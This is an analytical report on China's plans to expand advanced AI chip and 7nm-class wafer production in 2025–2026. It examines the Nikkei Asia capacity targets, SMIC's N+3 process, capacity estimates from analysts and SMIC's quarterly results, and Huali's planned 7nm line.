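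In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that China's chipmakers wanted to triple the country's output of AI processors in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) and Reuters' *China aims to triple AI chip output, reduce Nvidia's dependency* (2025) summarise the article. One plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips was due to start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. SMIC also planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026.

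It was unclear who owned the three plants. Huawei told the Financial Times that it had no plans for its own factories. In their summaries, Reuters says Huawei aims to start production at the first plant, while TrendForce says the plant will make Huawei's chips. TrendForce's version fits Huawei's denial better.

The planned capacity is consistent with a tripling. According to TrendForce, the three new plants together could eventually exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines. If they do, and SMIC also doubles its existing 7nm capacity, the total would be more than three times the current level.

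The timing is less convincing, because a plant that opens in the middle of 2026 needs months to install and adjust its machines, and each wafer then spends more than three months in production. The new plants could contribute only a small part of their eventual output in 2026. To triple the number of AI chips that year, chipmakers would also have needed to raise yields or switch lines over from phone processors. In February 2026, Tobin's sources said SMIC was still struggling to produce enough chips and that its chips were prone to defects.

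There was enough demand for the added capacity. Huawei was the largest customer for SMIC's 7nm lines, and the expansion would leave more room for smaller AI chip designers such as Cambricon, MetaX and Biren. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 rose more than 40-fold to 2.88 billion yuan ($403 million), and it won approval to raise about $600 million. Four smaller AI chip companies, including Biren and MetaX, had raised roughly $3 billion from investors and hoped to list their shares. Still, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips and had tried Chinese ones only on a small scale.

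### N+3 and the Kirin 9030

SMIC also brought a denser process into production during this period. Huawei's Mate 80 phones went on sale in late 2025 with a new processor, the Kirin 9030. Observers had guessed that SMIC made it with a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights took the chip apart, measured its structures and identified the process as N+3, a "scaled extension" of N+2, according to Reuters' *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip* (2025).

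TechInsights later reconstructed the manufacturing sequence in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which covers the spacing of every wiring level and the full set of masks. In June 2026 STEEL Team and colleagues published measurements from their own cross-sections and compared them with TSMC's N6 process. Some values below are derived from the percentage changes they reported.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
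|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wires (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Pitch of the next layer (M1) | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of the layer above (M2) | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |

The area of a standard cell is its height times its width, and the width is a multiple of the distance between gates. The same cell therefore takes up about 18% less area on N+3 than on N+2, so a wafer can hold about 22% more cells. Memory cells shrank by about 19%, although STEEL Team and colleagues point out that N+2's memory cells were unusually large.

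SMIC achieved part of this gain with finer patterning. With DUV light, double patterning (SADP) can just about produce wires 38 to 40 nm apart, but not 32.5 nm. The cross-sections indicate that SMIC used quadruple patterning (SAQP) for the lowest wires, as well as for the fins. At 32.5 nm, the wires are closer together than those in Intel's current laptop processors, which are 36 nm apart and made with Intel's much newer 18A process. Yet N+3 has 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than 18A, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* also notes, so a single pitch is a poor guide to how advanced a process is.

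SMIC also shortened its cells by placing the gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do in N6. Each N+3 transistor has only two fins, and the barrier between neighbouring cells is one gate spacing wide, down from two in older processes. A transistor with fewer fins takes up less room but carries less current, so TSMC also offers N6 customers a larger cell with three fins for circuits that need to be fast. STEEL Team and colleagues found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030.

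N+3 requires more patterning steps than N+2, so the same machines can finish fewer wafers. But each N+3 wafer holds more dies, so a factory that switches from N+2 still makes more working chips if its wafer output falls by less than 18% and its yield doesn't drop. Whether SMIC meets those conditions isn't publicly known.

N+3 needs about a fifth more silicon than TSMC's 5nm process for the same logic because it is less dense. The density gap with Samsung may be smaller for memory. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that N+3's densest memory cell has an area of 0.026 square micrometres, close to that of the cells in Samsung's 7nm and 5nm processes.

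They also worked out how SMIC could match the density of TSMC's 5nm process without EUV. A hypothetical N+4 would have gates 54 nm apart and cells 198 nm high. If SMIC kept its current arrangement of wires, two more wiring layers would need quadruple patterning. Each change is plausible, but together they would make N+4 harder to develop than N+3 was.

### Performance, power and large AI chips

The Kirin 9030 is almost the same size as its predecessor, the Kirin 9020, which SMIC made on N+2. Huawei used the space saved by the denser process for another processor core, larger caches and six graphics units instead of four. Graphics performance rose by 70% to 79% in two tests. The smallest processor cores did 45% more integer arithmetic for the same energy, but the medium-sized ones did 7% less, because their power use rose faster than their speed. Neither type of core could sustain its rated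 maximum frequency.

In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) likewise called the gap with foreign chips significant. Much of that gap comes from comparisons with chips made on TSMC's newest processes. Apple's M1, made on TSMC's 5nm process in 2020, is a better test of how N+3 compares with 5nm. At a similar power of 4.5 watts, the M1's fast core does 57% more integer arithmetic than the Kirin 9030's fastest core.

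Most of the M1's lead comes from doing 35% more work per clock cycle, and the rest from a clock speed about 16% higher. Work per cycle depends mainly on the core's design, although a denser process leaves designers more room for large cores. The clock speed a chip can reach at a given power depends more directly on the process. Huawei could therefore narrow the gap with a better design, but probably not close it.

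TechInsights is more pessimistic about using N+3 for AI. Its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that the process works for phone processors but is not viable for the much larger chips in data centres, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process will lead to low yields.

By the simple yield formula, if 80% of Kirin 9030 dies worked, about 38% of 600-square-millimetre dies would work. If 60% of the Kirin dies worked, only 11% of the larger dies would. The Kirin yields here are hypothetical because SMIC doesn't publish any. Besides switching off damaged units, an AI chip designer can divide a processor into smaller dies or stay with N+2, which SMIC has had longer to refine. TechInsights' argument therefore applies more strongly to large single dies on N+3 than to Chinese AI chips in general. TechInsights itself expects China might continue with N+3 even if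 it isn't a commercial success.

Huawei has also begun stacking chips to get around the limits of the process. Its LogicFolding method splits a block of logic across dies bonded face to face, which shortens the wires between transistors. The Kirin 9050 Pro is the first Huawei chip to use it, according to Bùi in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Stacking fits more transistors into the same footprint, but each layer still has to come from a wafer, so Huawei will need more wafers for the same number of chips if it uses the method widely.

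Huali may also supply some of those wafers, alongside SMIC. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali at the government's direction. With a licence, Huali could add advanced capacity without developing a 7nm process from scratch.

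## February 2026: what Nikkei Asia reported and what its numbers mean

By early 2026 SMIC had two advanced processes in production, and Huali was preparing a 7nm line. On 25 February Nikkei Asia reported that China wanted to expand this production, citing two unnamed people. They put current output of "relatively advanced chips" at fewer than 20,000 wafers and said the country wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Only one of them described the larger target, an additional 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. The article cites no government document for either target, and SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei did not respond to requests for comment.

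Nikkei Asia doubted that output could grow so much, since export controls limit China's access to the best machines and Chinese substitutes still perform far worse. One person it interviewed said the main bottleneck was still "the quality and quantity of the output". An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC thought equipment restrictions would make it hard to expand very quickly. Mark Li, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, was more positive. His checks with suppliers showed that China's leading chipmakers were adding capacity and moving to more advanced nodes. But the article quotes no wafer figures from him, so his remarks support the claim that China is expanding advanced production, but not the size of the planned increase.

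Nikkei Asia's sources thought that even a drastic increase in output was unlikely to meet all of China's demand for advanced logic chips. Huawei gets the most support when governments allocate production capacity, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, Sugon and smaller developers such as Moore Threads and MetaX.

### Wafers per month or per year

Nikkei Asia gave no unit of time for its figures. Neither did Manekar's Reuters summary the same day or TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *China Seeks to Expand Advanced Chip Production Fivefold* presents the 20,000 and the 100,000 as monthly output, and Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* gives all three figures as wafer starts per month. Neither names another source for the unit, and both were probably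 following the industry's habit of stating capacity per month.

If the figures were annual, the plan would be far smaller, because 20,000 wafers a year is about 1,700 a month, 100,000 is about 8,300 and 500,000 is about 42,000.

A baseline of 1,700 wafers a month is very hard to reconcile with other evidence. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* forecast that SMIC would have advanced capacity of nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. Even if that forecast was much too high, it is unlikely to have been wrong by a factor of 30.

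Huali's plans also fit poorly with annual figures. Two people told Reuters that the company wanted an initial 7nm capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. heise expects this to be mainly enough for small-scale production. If the national figures were annual, 3,000 wafers a month from Huali would nearly triple the country's output and provide more than a third of the 100,000-wafer target.

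Huawei's phone sales independently suggest that 20,000 wafers a year is too low. The research group Epoch AI notes that Huawei ships phones in the tens of millions. By area alone, a wafer fits about 500 Kirin 9030 dies, so 20,000 wafers a year could supply at most 10 million phones, even with a perfect yield and no wafers used for AI processors. Some Huawei phones may use chips from older processes, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

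The baseline and the 100,000 target are therefore very likely monthly figures, but this is less certain for the 2030 target. An extra 500,000 wafers a month would roughly equal SMIC's current capacity at all nodes. Nikkei Asia's sources also said that a drastic increase would pose no immediate threat to TSMC or Samsung, which fits 100,000 wafers a month better than 600,000.

The 2030 target of another 500,000 wafers is probably monthly too, but this reading rests on the wording of a single second-hand statement. The person who described the target could have meant 500,000 a year even if the other figures were monthly. China would then add 42,000 wafers a month to the first 100,000, for a much more believable total of 142,000. But Nikkei Asia called the 2030 target "even more aggressive" than the first one, and this would be a slowdown. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in two years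 means raising monthly output by 40,000 each year, while the further 42,000 would be spread over the following two or three years. The article also gives the two targets in consecutive sentences without indicating that the unit changes.

### How much capacity China already has

Fewer than 20,000 wafers is low compared with outside estimates, even as a monthly figure. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative and left out the factories they believe Huawei is building for itself. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7nm by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

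Part of the difference could come from comparing output with capacity. But if both figures were right, SMIC would be using less than 45% of its advanced lines while customers waited for wafers and its factories as a whole ran at 97% of capacity. That could happen for a few months while new lines start up. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts the company had bought some key machines early and might be unable to use them in 2026 because it had not yet obtained the equipment that goes with them. An estimate based on machine purchases would count those machines as capacity before they processed any wafers.

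It is also possible that SemiAnalysis was too optimistic, or that Nikkei Asia's sources were counting more narrowly. The first target is five times a baseline of 20,000, but only about twice a baseline of 45,000 or 50,000.

A client note from the bank UBS, quoted by Tom's Hardware, is harder to interpret. UBS wrote that the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced factories could reach 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more in 2026, "from" 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. Earlier discussions with people in the industry had suggested that China was aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027.

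The word "expansion" suggests that UBS's figures are the capacity added each year, though Tom's Hardware takes the 30,000 to 50,000 to be China's existing capacity. Reading them as additions also fits better with the target for 2027. If 50,000 to 60,000 were the total at the end of 2026, China would have to add 90,000 to 110,000 in 2027. If the figures are additions, China would add 80,000 to 110,000 over 2025 and 2026 and need at most another 40,000 to 80,000 in 2027.

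The definition of "advanced" is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware applies UBS's figures to 22/28nm processes and everything denser, although the sentences it quotes mention no node. Under that definition, many of the wafers would not be for 7nm chips. That would explain how China could add at least 30,000 wafers a month of "advanced" capacity in 2025 and still produce fewer than 20,000 by Nikkei Asia's count. Factories that had installed their machines but barely started production would also explain it.

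| Source | What the figure covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia, two people | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips (monthly unit inferred) | Under 20,000 in early 2026; target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC's capacity at advanced nodes | Nearly 50,000 in 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
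| CSIS, quoted by Wccftech | SMIC's target for 7nm capacity | 50,000 by the end of 2025 |
| UBS, quoted by Tom's Hardware | Capacity added each year at several "advanced" factories, possibly including 22/28nm | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |
| UBS, quoted by Tom's Hardware | Reported Chinese target for total "advanced" capacity | 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Reuters, carried by Dawn | Huali's planned 7nm capacity | A few thousand by the end of 2026 |

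These sources are not fully independent, since analysts and journalists may well have spoken to the same people in the industry. All of them point to growth, and most put the 2025 level in the tens of thousands of wafers a month.

The expansion plans of August 2025, also summarised in Free Malaysia Today's *China aims to triple AI chip output, reducing Nvidia's dependency* (2025), allow a rough check on the first target of 100,000 wafers a month. If everything went to plan, total capacity would be somewhat more than three times SMIC's 7nm capacity at the time. That is a little over 60,000 wafers a month if SMIC started from 20,000, which is well short of the target, or more than 135,000 if it started from 45,000, which is close to the figure UBS heard for the end of 2027. The known projects can therefore reach 100,000 only if SMIC's capacity was already well above what Nikkei Asia's sources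 described, or if Huali and others contribute a great deal.

### The growth needed by 2030

The 2030 target of an "additional" 500,000 wafers a month most naturally means a total of 600,000, because Nikkei Asia gives it directly after the 100,000 planned for the next two years. It could also mean 500,000 on top of the current level, for a total of about 520,000. Some readers take 500,000 to be the total. The Tom's Hardware headline has China "targeting half a million monthly by 2030", but the article's text describes an additional 500,000.

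"By 2030" could also mean the beginning or the end of that year. The table shows the average annual growth each version requires, calculated as (target ÷ 20,000)^(1/n) − 1, where n is the number of years from the end of 2025.

| Reading | Total in 2030 | Multiple of 20,000 | Growth per year to the end of 2030 | Growth per year to the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 in total | 500,000 | 25 | 90% | 124% |
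| 500,000 on top of the current level | 520,000 | 26 | 92% | 126% |
| 500,000 on top of 100,000 | 600,000 | 30 | 97% | 134% |

Under every reading, China must roughly double its advanced production every year until the end of 2030, or grow faster still if the deadline is the start of that year. The starting point affects the required growth rate more than the choice of reading does. The calculation compares present output with future capacity, which exaggerates the growth if existing lines are not yet full. With a starting capacity of 45,000, China would need to grow by 62% to 68% a year to reach a total of 500,000 to 600,000 at the end of 2030.

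That is still about twice the rate in the SemiAnalysis forecast. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to grow by a third in each of 2026 and 2027. If it kept growing at that pace, it would have capacity for about 190,000 wafers a month at the end of 2030. Huawei's own factories would add to this, but would have to be far larger than SMIC to make up the difference.

Growth rates also don't show how much capacity China would have to add each year. If it reaches 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and adds another 500,000 in the next three years, it would need to add about 167,000 a year, nearly three times the 60,000 at the top of UBS's range for 2026. Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in 2026 across all its processes. If China kept adding 60,000 a year from 2026 to 2030, it would gain 300,000, which would count fully towards the target only if all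 of it was 7nm-class.

Forecasts of equipment spending do not show additions accelerating in this way. In *China Semicap*, a Bernstein research note from May, Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) expected spending on chipmaking equipment in China to rise from $58 billion in 2026 to $77 billion in 2028. Memory factories account for most of the upward revision in that forecast. For logic chips, which include processors of all kinds, the analysts projected roughly flat spending over the three years. At constant prices, flat spending buys about the same amount of new capacity each year.

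Lin and colleagues stressed that they had little visibility and that their logic forecast could be too low, because demand for AI chips was growing and both governments were keeping Nvidia's products out of China. Chipmakers could also move money from mature lines to advanced ones. But the analysts expected AI to increase demand for mature chips too, which limits how much money chipmakers can move.

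The target would be much easier to reach if it covered more than 7nm-class chips. Nikkei Asia's sentence about the additional 500,000 wafers doesn't name a node, and only the surrounding text implies that they are advanced. If the person was thinking of 28nm and below, as UBS may have been, SMIC, Hua Hong and other foundries could contribute capacity they can build with fewer restrictions. Most readers understood the plan differently, and nothing else in the article supports this reading.

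### Comparison with TSMC and with Chinese memory makers

A Chinese total of 500,000 to 600,000 advanced wafers a month would be 38% to 46% of the 1.3 million that heise gives for TSMC at all nodes. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gives a figure for TSMC's newest process that equals China's first target. China's 2030 total would be five or six times that figure, but TSMC also has 3nm, 5nm and 7nm lines, so the ratio of China's advanced capacity to TSMC's would be considerably lower.

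Equal numbers of wafers would not mean equal numbers of chips or equal computing power. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P, an improved 3nm process, at 224 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice the density of SMIC's N+3. At the same yield, 600,000 N+3 wafers would hold about as many transistors as 300,000 N3P wafers. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be about 20% denser than N+3, but it expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead by moving to a denser process too.

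Chinese companies do operate at this scale in memory chips. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest maker of DRAM, had a capacity of just over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI cites estimates that all of China's DRAM makers together could reach 1.4 million a month by the end of 2030. Lin and colleagues report that Chinese memory companies can get a new clean room running within a year, while foreign competitors need two to three years.

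China might therefore be able to supply the buildings, money and staff for 500,000 wafers a month. The comparison is weaker for equipment, because SMIC has been on the US Entity List since 2020. CXMT was not on the list when Patel and colleagues wrote, and it had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 in case it was added.

### Reports since February 2026

Later reports describe a continuing shortage but give no new count of advanced wafers. In July, Liang and Li (2026) wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity was a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them.

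This seems to contradict SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues had predicted that by the end of 2025 the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend processors would shift from SMIC to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips packaged beside an AI processor. Epoch AI also considers HBM the limit on Huawei's production in 2026. But Huawei gets the most support in the allocation of advanced capacity, and the other designers share what remains. Huawei can therefore run short of memory while its smaller competitors run short of wafers. If so, a wafer shortage at those companies is weak evidence of how fast SMIC's total capacity is growing.

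GMT8 Press' *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs* summarises a report in which Morgan Stanley saw substantial progress over the previous 12 months in easing the shortages of equipment and foundry capacity. The bank forecast that, with the expected government support, China would meet its "core sovereignty needs" around 2028. The summary doesn't give these needs in wafers. They could be far below total demand, so China could meet them and still miss both of the targets that Nikkei Asia reported.

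Reuters reported in November that SMIC expected the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Nikkei Asia's first target is a fivefold rise in output within one to two years, which means by February 2028 at the latest, so SMIC was predicting a shortage for almost the whole period. Demand could outgrow supply even if the expansion goes to plan, as Nikkei Asia's sources had expected.

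## 2026: the factories of SMIC, Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked companies

Nikkei Asia named SMIC, Hua Hong and several Huawei-linked companies as the producers planning the increase. Only SMIC already sells 7nm-class chips in quantity. The others are preparing a process, building a plant or testing equipment, and almost everything known about their work on advanced chips comes from unnamed sources.

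| Producer | Site | Advanced work | Planned capacity (wafers per month) | Owners or backers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Shanghai and Beijing | N+2 and N+3 | About 40,000 more in 2026, across all nodes | Listed company; outside investors in some subsidiaries | Teardowns confirm the chips; unnamed sources describe the Beijing work |
| Huali | Fab 6, Shanghai | 7nm process | A few thousand by the end of 2026 | Hua Hong Group, under Shanghai's state-asset regulator | Unnamed sources |
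| PengXinWei | Southern China | Research and pilot lines for Huawei | No figure | Linked to Huawei | Unnamed sources |
| Dongguan Guangmao | Dongguan | Chips denser than 10nm | No figure | Dongguan city government and Huawei | Unnamed sources |
| JHICC | Fujian province | Trials of Chinese tools and materials | No figure | No backer named | Unnamed sources |

### SMIC in Shanghai and Beijing

SMIC first made 7nm-class chips in Shanghai. Three people told Nikkei Asia that co-chief executive Liang Mong Song was then the top technical adviser on repeating the approach at its Beijing plants. The article doesn't give either site's capacity or Beijing's progress. Teardowns can't provide these details either, because they show that SMIC made a chip but not which factory it came from.

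When a chipmaker moves a process to a second site, engineers have to adjust each step until the new plant's wafers match those from the first. Two machines of the same model behave slightly differently, and a process with many patterning passes tolerates only small errors. A plant in Beijing could therefore have the machines for 7nm production long before its yields equal those in Shanghai.

Trade data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found in March that growth in China's imports of chipmaking equipment had slowed, while deliveries had become more concentrated in Shanghai, Beijing and the southern province of Guangdong. It linked the pattern partly to advanced processes. But SMIC also makes older types of chips in Shanghai and Beijing, and regional totals don't separate the machines for those chips from the machines for advanced ones.

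According to Electronics360 (2025), SMIC was also buying the remaining 49% of its Beijing subsidiary, Semiconductor Manufacturing North China (SMNC), for $5.79 billion at the end of 2025. TrendForce reported that SMIC planned to pay in shares. The purchase gives SMIC more of SMNC's profits but adds no machines, and Electronics360 described SMNC as a way to strengthen SMIC in mature nodes.

A second deal is more relevant to 7nm. SMIC and other investors agreed to raise the registered capital of another subsidiary, SMSC, from $6.5 billion to $10.1 billion. SMIC set up SMSC in Shanghai for processes of 14nm and below, so the additional $3.6 billion is probably the clearest public sign of investment in advanced production. The sum doesn't show how much 7nm capacity it will buy.

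### Machines without a complete production line

SMIC spent $8.1 billion on new plant and equipment in 2025, more than it had first planned. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said on an earnings call in February 2026 that the company had bought equipment early for capacity it had already planned, because customers wanted more chips, the external environment was changing and suppliers were taking longer to deliver (*SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*, transcribed by 業績會第一現場).

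Because of this early buying, SMIC has key machines in 2026 but lacks the supporting equipment to form complete production lines with them. Allowing for this mismatch, Zhao forecast that SMIC would add about 40,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in 2026, compared with about 50,000 in 2025. Capital spending was to stay roughly the same, so each wafer of new monthly capacity would cost about $200,000 instead of $160,000. Part of that increase may be spending on machines that only start work in 2027.

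A production line can process only as many wafers as its slowest step allows. If a factory has enough scanners and etching machines for 10,000 wafers a month but enough inspection machines for only 6,000, its capacity is 6,000, and two-fifths of its scanner time goes unused.

In his prepared remarks, Zhao didn't say which machines were missing or which nodes they were for. US export controls are a likely cause, since SMIC could still buy some ASML scanners for years after American toolmakers had to stop supplying its advanced factories. But long delivery times could cause the same mismatch at a plant for older chips, so his statement doesn't prove that 7nm lines are idle.

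New machines also need time to reach full performance. In May 2025, GMT8Press' *SMIC International* (2025) reported that yields had fluctuated at SMIC after it installed many new tools in the first quarter. Tests showed that the tools' performance needed improvement, and an incident during annual maintenance worsened the problem. Zhao expected the effects to last another four to five months.

### SMIC's results through September 2026

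By the end of September, SMIC was behind the pace it needed to add 40,000 wafers of capacity in 2026. The table combines figures from the February call with later ones from TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026), Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) and 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). The first-quarter revenue and capacity are calculated from the reported second-quarter growth rates.

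| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.49bn | about $2.5bn | $3.01bn | $3.19bn |
| Gross margin | 19.2% | 20.1% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Utilisation | 95.7% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Monthly capacity (8-inch equivalents) | 1.059m | about 1.078m | 1.097m | 1.117m |
| Capacity added (12-inch wafers a month) | 16,000 | about 8,500 | 8,000 | about 9,000 |

SMIC's additions in the first three quarters come to about 26,000 wafers a month. It would need another 14,000 in the fourth quarter, well above its quarterly pace so far in 2026 but slightly less than it added in the last quarter of 2025.

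Even the full 40,000 is only half of the 80,000 advanced wafers a month that China must add to get from 20,000 to its national target of 100,000. SMIC could supply the whole increase if it added 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year for two years and used all of it for 7nm-class chips, but it would then have no new capacity for anything else.

The same figure limits how far SMIC can have carried out an earlier reported plan to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. SMIC's shares jumped by more than 10% in August 2025 on the report, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. With 40,000 new wafers in total, SMIC can double its 7nm capacity only if it started with 40,000 or fewer, or if it converts older lines. SemiAnalysis forecasts an increase from 45,000 to 60,000 during 2026, which is more plausible and would take up three-eighths of the planned additions.

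Zhao has mostly spoken publicly about other chips. In August he said that orders for the chips that surround AI processors in a server, such as those that manage power, far exceeded expectations. Customers had booked SMIC's production of one type of power-management chip, made with a process called BCD, until the end of 2027. TrendForce reported that SMIC was reconsidering its expansion plans and could install more equipment in existing factories with space. That is quicker than building a new plant, but the demand Zhao described was for mature nodes.

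SMIC also wanted to keep utilisation near 95% and hold back about 5% of capacity for research and development. Engineers need wafers to improve N+3 or develop its successor, but utilisation reached 97.3% in the third quarter, which suggests that customers' orders took some of that reserve.

The shortage has let SMIC charge more. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported in August that the company had told customers to expect "fairer pricing". According to 凤凰网, SMIC earned an average of $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent wafer (about $2,270 per 12-inch wafer) in the third quarter, 11% more than a year earlier. The average also rises when SMIC sells a larger share of expensive products, so not all of the 11% is an increase in prices.

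*中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), a note from Everbright Securities, reported that the price increases SMIC had negotiated were taking effect in batches. SMIC's management expected revenue to grow by another 4% to 6% in the fourth quarter, about half of it from higher volume and half from prices and product mix. Management saw no basis for raising prices on chips for phones and cheaper consumer goods, where demand remained weak.

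Zhao expected the shortage to last until the middle or second half of 2028, and said computing chips might stay scarce even after that (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

### Why SMIC's accounts do not reveal its 7nm output

SMIC reports its revenue by region, wafer size and type of end product, but not by node. In the third quarter, 90.8% of revenue came from China, and 12-inch wafers brought in 78.9% of wafer revenue. SMIC uses 12-inch wafers for all its 7nm chips but also for most of its 28nm and 40nm chips, so the 12-inch share doesn't show how much revenue comes from 7nm.

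The split by product is only slightly more useful:

| Share of wafer revenue | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 21.5% | 14.3% |
| Computers and tablets | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| Consumer electronics | 43.4% | 40.6% |
| Connected and wearable devices | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Industrial and automotive | 11.9% | 19.3% |

None of these categories is for data centres, so it's unclear where SMIC counts AI processors. The shift from phones to computers could mean that Huawei was using more of its 7nm wafers for AI and fewer for Kirin processors. The percentages also fit a different shift that 付 and 王 describe, in which SMIC moved capacity from phone and consumer chips to specialised memory and BCD.

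SMIC's accounts can be used to set a rough limit on its revenue per 7nm-class wafer. Phones and computers together brought in about $1 billion in the quarter. If all of SMIC's 7nm-class chips belong to those two categories and it sold 45,000 such wafers a month, it earned at most $7,400 per wafer, even if none of that revenue came from older chips. At 20,000 a month, the limit would be about $16,600. Knowing the price of a 7nm wafer could help rule out the higher volumes, but SMIC doesn't publish it.

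Profits are also an unclear guide to SMIC's 7nm output, because higher utilisation, higher prices and a more valuable product mix all raise the gross margin, whether or not the company makes more 7nm chips. 凤凰网 calculated that outside investors in SMIC's subsidiaries received 34% of its third-quarter profit. Both SMSC and SMNC have had such investors, so this share doesn't separate out the profit from the advanced lines.

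The brokerage Caitong Securities expected SMIC's revenue to rise from $12.3 billion in 2026 to $16.2 billion in 2028 (文, 2026, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*). If SMIC supplied all 80,000 of the additional advanced wafers a month that China wants, this growth would come to about $4,000 per wafer, even with no growth in the rest of its business. That is less than twice SMIC's present average for all 12-inch wafers, although 7nm wafers normally sell for several times as much as mature ones. Caitong's analysts therefore either doubted that SMIC would expand this fast or expected other companies to add much of the capacity.

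### Huali's 7nm line at Fab 6

The second Chinese source of 7nm chips is to be Hua Hong Fab 6 in Shanghai, which makes logic chips at 28nm and 22nm. Four people told Reuters in March 2026 that Huali was preparing a 7nm process there, in the article carried by Dawn. The evidence for the details varies:

| Detail | Reuters' sources |
|---|---|
| Huawei has worked with Hua Hong on the 7nm technology | Three people |
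| Initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, with more to follow | Two people |
| Research began in 2025 with help from Chinese toolmakers, including Huawei-backed SiCarrier | One person |
| Biren is using the line for test versions of its AI chips | One person |

Reuters could not find out how Huali had achieved the process, how efficient the line was or which main suppliers had equipped it. Hua Hong, Huali and Huawei did not comment.

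Huali took less than 15 months to get from the start of research to customers' test designs, which is very fast for a factory whose best process was 22nm. SMIC took two years to go from 14nm to N+1. If SMIC is licensing its processes to Huali, as SemiAnalysis reports, Huali started with a working process, which would explain much of the speed. Reuters' sources mentioned help from Huawei but not from SMIC.

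Biren's test designs show that the process had advanced far enough for a customer to try it. At this stage, called tape-out, a designer has masks made from a finished design and receives a small number of chips to test. The designer may find faults and have to revise the masks, and the foundry still has to raise the yield before mass production makes sense. Biren has a strong reason to accept an unproven process because it lost access to TSMC after the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2023.

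By early December 2026, no company statement or news report had confirmed whether Huali would meet its year-end aim. Even if it did, this would add little output in 2026, because a wafer spends more than three months in production and one that enters the line in October comes out in 2027. At 3,000 wafers a month, Fab 6 would provide 3% of the first national target.

### What Hua Hong bought in September 2026

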